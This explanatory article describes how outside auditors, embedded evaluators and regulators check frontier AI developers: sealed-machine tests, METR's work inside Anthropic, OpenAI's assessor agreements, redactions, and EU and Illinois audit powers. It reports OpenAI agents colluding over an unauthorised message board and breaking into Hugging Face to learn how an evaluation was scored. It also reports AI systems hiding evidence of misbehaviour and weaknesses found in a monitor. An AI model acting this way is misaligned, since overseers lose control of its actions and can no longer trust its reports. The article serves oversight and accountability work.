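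| How an operator could cheat | Forge an attestation, or change something unmeasured | Recognise the auditor and send her to the genuine model |

After a safety test, a developer is more likely to serve a slightly retrained or compressed version of the tested model than an unrelated one. Statistical tests are weakest at detecting these close variants. They are more useful against resellers that substitute a much cheaper model.

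An outsider also can't calculate *API-TAIL*'s scores for a secret model, because the calculation requires the weights. A sealed machine might solve this problem. The auditor could collect answers from Google's public service, take them into the TEE along with her questions, and have the tested copy of Gemini score them there. Without seeing the weights, she would learn whether the public service seemed to run the same model. None of the trials tested this method, and it would still miss closely related models, but it wouldn't require Google to move its whole service into TEEs.

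### Which audits fit in a sealed machine

A fixed benchmark suits a sealed machine because the auditor writes the code once, both sides approve it, and it can then run on thousands of questions. It can run again on the next version of the model with little extra work. The questions stay secret, so the auditor can reuse them.

Open-ended probing is harder because the tester bases each question on the previous answer. If a model's refusal to discuss a poison seems uncertain, a good tester will rephrase the request, try another language or pretend to be a doctor. She can do this in a sealed machine if the developer has approved a general program for sending prompts, as she would to an ordinary chatbot. But if she needs new code for each idea, the developer has to approve it every time. In the 2024 trial, people spent nearly 27 minutes on a single computation. At that rate, fifty would take more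 than 22 hours, although reviewers would presumably get faster.

Interpretability research faces a more basic obstacle. To understand why a model gave an answer, a researcher looks at its internal values, follows up on anything odd and often changes direction. Bucknall and colleagues note that a developer may want to keep those values secret because outsiders could use them to reconstruct the model. A fake version of the model is little help because its internal values are meaningless and contain none of the oddities the researcher is looking for.

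Some white-box tests would still work in a sealed evaluation. For the sycophancy test that Casper and colleagues describe, the auditor could write the classifier in advance, train it inside the TEE and take out only its accuracy, because she already knows what to measure. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that many evaluators ask for direct access to the weights when the stakes are high, for example to examine a model's internal values or change them and watch the effect.

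AI agents are harder to test this way, because they may need websites and other outside tools, while the evaluators' secrecy depends on restricting what leaves the machine. Trask and colleagues speculate that a TEE could also make such tests safer, because if a model tampered with its own weights or test software, the hash would no longer match and the machine would halt. That would require something to keep measuring the software while it runs, which ordinary attestation doesn't do.

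## METR at Anthropic, assessors at OpenAI, and inspectors with legal powers

A sealed machine can run a test that both sides have approved in advance, but it can't establish whether AI is speeding up a company's research or whether staff would notice a model misbehaving. To answer important questions like these, an auditor needs internal records and conversations with employees. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began arranging for outside evaluators to work on such questions inside the companies. These evaluators get their access by contract, while regulators in the EU can demand it by law.

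Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why an evaluator would want to work inside the company. Outsiders had often tested only the final checkpoint, the saved copy of the weights the company was about to release, although OpenAI had shared some earlier checkpoints since GPT-4. Apollo Research argues that a model can do serious harm while only the company's staff are using it, and that much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the break-in because it happened much earlier in development.

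### Six METR employees inside Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026).

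Anthropic reasons that it can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It therefore shows the material to evaluators, who publish their conclusions and as much of the evidence as they can. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive information.

The comparison with the risk team only roughly indicates whether METR has access to production. Risk assessors need test results, internal reports and perhaps records of how staff use the models. They have no obvious need for a remote shell on the servers that answer customers, and none of these accounts mentions one. If Anthropic's risk team can't log in to production, METR presumably can't either.

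The company's equipment also gives some protection if criminals attack the evaluator. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public infrastructure, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Broader credentials at Anthropic would make METR a more attractive target.

Anthropic also works with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture, which have less access, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic says evaluators should be expert and independent, which includes owning no shares in the company. But the company decides which organisations qualify, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

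### OpenAI's four agreements

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, depending on their work. The list includes model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems, technical documents and conversations with staff. Each assessor has a different task:

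| Assessor | What it will study | What it can open |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and behaviour they have flagged |
| Goodfire, an interpretability company | What happens inside models during training | The models' internal values, which it will analyse on its own platform |
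| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | How well OpenAI's tests detect problems such as deception | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |

None of these descriptions includes administrative access to the servers that answer customers. Apollo Research comes closest to examining live activity, because one of its questions is whether models have tried to undermine safeguards while OpenAI's staff were using them. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months.

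OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its six-week pilot is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees.

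Even those conversations are restricted. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial discussion. This could deter an employee who wants to report a problem discreetly. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

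Apollo Research also has difficulty publishing what an employee tells it. It needs either independent evidence or a formal statement from OpenAI confirming the information. OpenAI calls this statement an attestation, but it is only the company's word and is not backed by hardware. If OpenAI declines to give one, Apollo Research may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

### Who can redact or delay

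All of these arrangements let the company remove some information before the public sees it:

| Arrangement | What the company can do | What the evaluator can still tell the public |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Require redactions | Whether important findings depended on redacted material |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How the redactions affected its conclusions |
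| Transluce at OpenAI | Request redactions, and block all results about models that only OpenAI uses | Which requests for access OpenAI approved or refused, and what difference this made |

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. That is reasonable when a report describes a security flaw the company is still fixing, as with Apple's delayed software images, but the public then has to wait for the report's other findings.

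The restriction on Transluce's results is more serious because Transluce can't publish what it finds about unreleased models, and Apollo Research's main argument for embedding evaluators is that models can be dangerous before release. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone other than OpenAI's managers will see them. It can also take disputes about access or redactions to that committee.

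Goodfire will publish some findings, but it writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the results to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than an independent assessment. The work may still make the models safer, but it gives outsiders less reason to believe OpenAI's claims.

### How METR measured Anthropic's research

METR's November report on Anthropic is the best example so far of what deep access can produce. METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, so much of the work came before the October announcement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team amounted to about two and a half full-time people. They held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

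METR wanted to know how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's development of new models. If each model helps build a better one, progress could outpace outside oversight. Someone watching only public releases might miss the change, because a model can help Anthropic's researchers for months before its release, or without ever being released. METR's data included the date each internal model became available to most employees, so the team could put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

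The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The confidence interval does not account for this uncertainty. A slow period at Anthropic before October 2025 could also make the later rise look larger than it was. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

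Most of METR's team concluded from these figures, the interviews and other internal evidence that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate did double, other factors would have raised it by only about 20%.

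The interviews helped METR interpret the numbers. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that AI had led them to try far more ideas. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. A researcher who prepares ten experiments in an afternoon may still have to wait for computers to run them, and all ten may fail.

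### A public report and a private one

METR's access also let it compare what Anthropic told the public with what it had written privately. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the February edition of Anthropic's public risk report. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the conclusion relied on a small staff survey with badly framed questions.

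The August edition stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Brinsa writes that the company's central estimate there was just below two, and that it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

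The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

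Nobody outside Anthropic could have found this discrepancy without the private version, but finding it didn't require access to servers. This is a strong argument for letting auditors read internal documents.

### What the public could check

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the team reports that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, and it included a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. These are some of the main kinds:

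| Evidence that METR saw | What readers received |
|---|---|
| Scores on the combined benchmark index | The estimated acceleration and how it varied with the method |
| Interviews and staff polls | Selected remarks and averages |
| Key intermediate measures of progress | A note that METR had seen them |
| Estimates of how much Anthropic's algorithms had improved | A note that METR had seen them |
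| Analysis of bottlenecks, and forecasts | A note that METR had seen them, without the details |

A reader can therefore question METR's use of the benchmark scores, but can't judge the evidence that persuaded the team most. If the hidden forecasts showed that progress was about to slow because Anthropic was running short of computing power, METR's conclusion about October could still be right, but a reader would worry less about the following year than if the forecasts showed no such limit.

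Anthropic says the redacted details could help other developers go faster. This concern is sensible because publishing a warning about accelerating research would do harm if competitors could use the details to accelerate their own. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping the details secret, and outsiders can't tell which reason applied to a particular redaction.

The chair of a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland office, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the unredacted report or the missing information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and described it as a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. In the United States, the journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena the company, and Mowshowitz (2026)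 supports her proposal in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR's review had limits besides redaction. According to Brinsa, METR did not test the unreleased models, and had not asked to, so its findings rest on internal data and what staff told it. Anthropic could decline individual requests for data. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so the public has no independent answer to that question.

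METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it used the company's models for free, mostly to analyse data. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. Such offers are hard to avoid because AI companies want to hire people who understand them well enough to audit them.

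These terms were still an improvement on some of METR's earlier work. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies shared their most capable internal models, and each approved what non-public information METR could disclose. In its November report, METR at least told readers where something was missing and how much it mattered.

### Reconstructing what 1,200 agents did

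The Anthropic assessment mostly used summaries and measurements, but investigating an incident requires records of what happened. In August, METR published an investigation of the agents that had broken into Hugging Face. METR found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

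An inspector could not have learned this by reading the agents' source code. Starting a fresh copy of the model would not have helped either, because a new group of agents might never set up a message board. She needs a record of the agents' messages, actions and written reasoning to count the participants and judge their motive. If the machines had deleted everything after each task, as some private AI services do, investigators would have had little evidence.

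OpenAI's agents were taking part in an evaluation, not answering customers. An AI company can therefore keep detailed records of its own agents' work while deleting customers' private requests. Those records will sometimes contain customers' information, for example when an internal agent analyses customers' data, and the company would then have to remove the personal details or limit who can read the records.

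The logs need protection, because an agent that can change them could hide what it did. METR argued in October that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour and that companies should treat their monitoring tools as critical to security. NIST had already warned that administrators might tamper with an audit of their own actions, and some AI agents now have similar powers.

METR has tested such monitoring from the inside. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new ones. Bot Mutiny reports that they examined the system as it existed on or before 21 July. OpenAI says it has since fixed the weaknesses that affected production, but METR has not verified this.

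The evaluators found the flaws, but no one outside OpenAI has confirmed that they are fixed in the live system. To check, the evaluators could repeat their attacks, or OpenAI could show that it is running the corrected version. A signed measurement of the monitoring software would help OpenAI do so, as long as it also covered the settings that determine which agents the software monitors.

### How much assurance an audit gives

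In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for comparing audits of different depth. Auditors at AAL-1 examine particular systems for a limited time, while those at AAL-4 continuously verify the company's claims, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for developers of the most capable AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

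Anthropic's approach of providing equipment and workspace fits their call for deep but secure access, as does OpenAI's secure on-site environment.

METR's work at Anthropic went much deeper than a few days of queries, but it was far from the fourth level. Anthropic supplied the records and could refuse requests. There is no sign that it falsified anything, and White writes that the company broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. But to rule out deception, an auditor would need to collect some of the data herself or get evidence that the company couldn't easily forge.

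Suppose an assessor wants to confirm that a company's safety filter covers every internal agent. She could ask the responsible engineer, read the configuration, or search the complete logs for agents that the filter missed. Each step gives stronger evidence than the last, but even the logs could omit a group of servers. She could catch that by comparing the logs with an independent inventory of the company's hardware. None of these steps requires permission to change what the servers run.

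### What European authorities can demand

An embedded assessor works on terms the company has accepted, and the company can refuse to renew the contract. The EU's AI Act gives public authorities powers that don't depend on the company's consent.

Article 74 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to choose between job applicants. Providers must give national market surveillance authorities full access to their documentation and to the data used to train and test the system, as far as the authorities need it for their work. Where appropriate, and with security safeguards, providers may have to give them remote access through an API or another technical tool.

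Access to source code has stricter conditions. The authority must give reasons for its request, and both of these must be true:

- It needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk AI.
- It has exhausted the tests and checks that it can make with the provider's data and documents, or these have proved insufficient.

Authorities can also use their general powers over products, including unannounced inspections and reverse engineering. Article 74 lets them exercise these two powers remotely. Another article lets them ask a provider for a high-risk system's automatically generated logs. These logs could give an investigator a record of real activity without a login to the servers. The Act requires authorities to protect the source code and trade secrets they receive.

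The rules such an inspection would enforce don't fully apply yet. Parliament and the EU's member states agreed in May 2026 to postpone the requirements for high-risk systems. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as toys and lifts.

Article 92 concerns general-purpose models, which include those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can evaluate a model to assess compliance when the information it requested from the provider isn't enough, or to investigate systemic risks from the most capable models. It must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. The Commission can then request access to the model through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including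 source code", and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

The request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, and set a deadline. The Commission has been able to enforce these powers since 2 August 2026. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI's assessors, by contrast, can only report that the company turned down a request.

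### The version on the regulator's desk

Neither article specifically requires a provider to give inspectors administrative access to production, or forbids it. Article 92's phrase about technical means is broad enough for the Commission to request many kinds of access. Because the Commission has to justify its requests, it would probably find a request for a separate copy of the model easier to defend than one for a login that also exposed users' conversations.

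The articles also don't require proof that the inspected version is the deployed one. Suppose a national authority receives the source code of a hiring tool and finds that it treats men and women equally. If the provider is running a later version that doesn't, the authority will reach the wrong conclusion about the deployed tool. The provider might face penalties for supplying misleading information, but only if someone noticed the discrepancy.

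An authority could reduce this risk without a change in the law. When it requests the source code, it could also ask for the build instructions, the hash of the finished program and a signed measurement from a live server. Many providers couldn't supply all of these today, because their builds aren't reproducible or their servers don't run in a trusted execution environment. The authority could instead send the same invented job applications to the live service and to the authority's own copy, and investigate any differences. This test gives weaker evidence, since the provider might recognise it, but it needs no special hardware.

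### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois will require regular audits of AI developers instead of waiting for an authority to open an investigation. Its law SB 315 was signed in July 2026 and takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, large developers of the most capable models must have an independent audit every year. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law with such a requirement.

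Under the Illinois requirement, a large developer can't stop having audits after an unfavourable report, which removes one weakness of the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI. However, the requirement doesn't in itself give the auditor a login to production or make the developer prove that its servers run the version she examined. The value of an Illinois audit will depend heavily on these details.

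Yearly audits can also leave changes unexamined for months. If an auditor finishes in March 2028 and the developer changes its model in April, her next visit might be eleven months away. Her report would be more useful if it listed the hashes of the model, server software and safety filters she examined. Customers and regulators could then ask the developer whether those versions were still running, and a developer whose servers support attestation could answer with a signed measurement.
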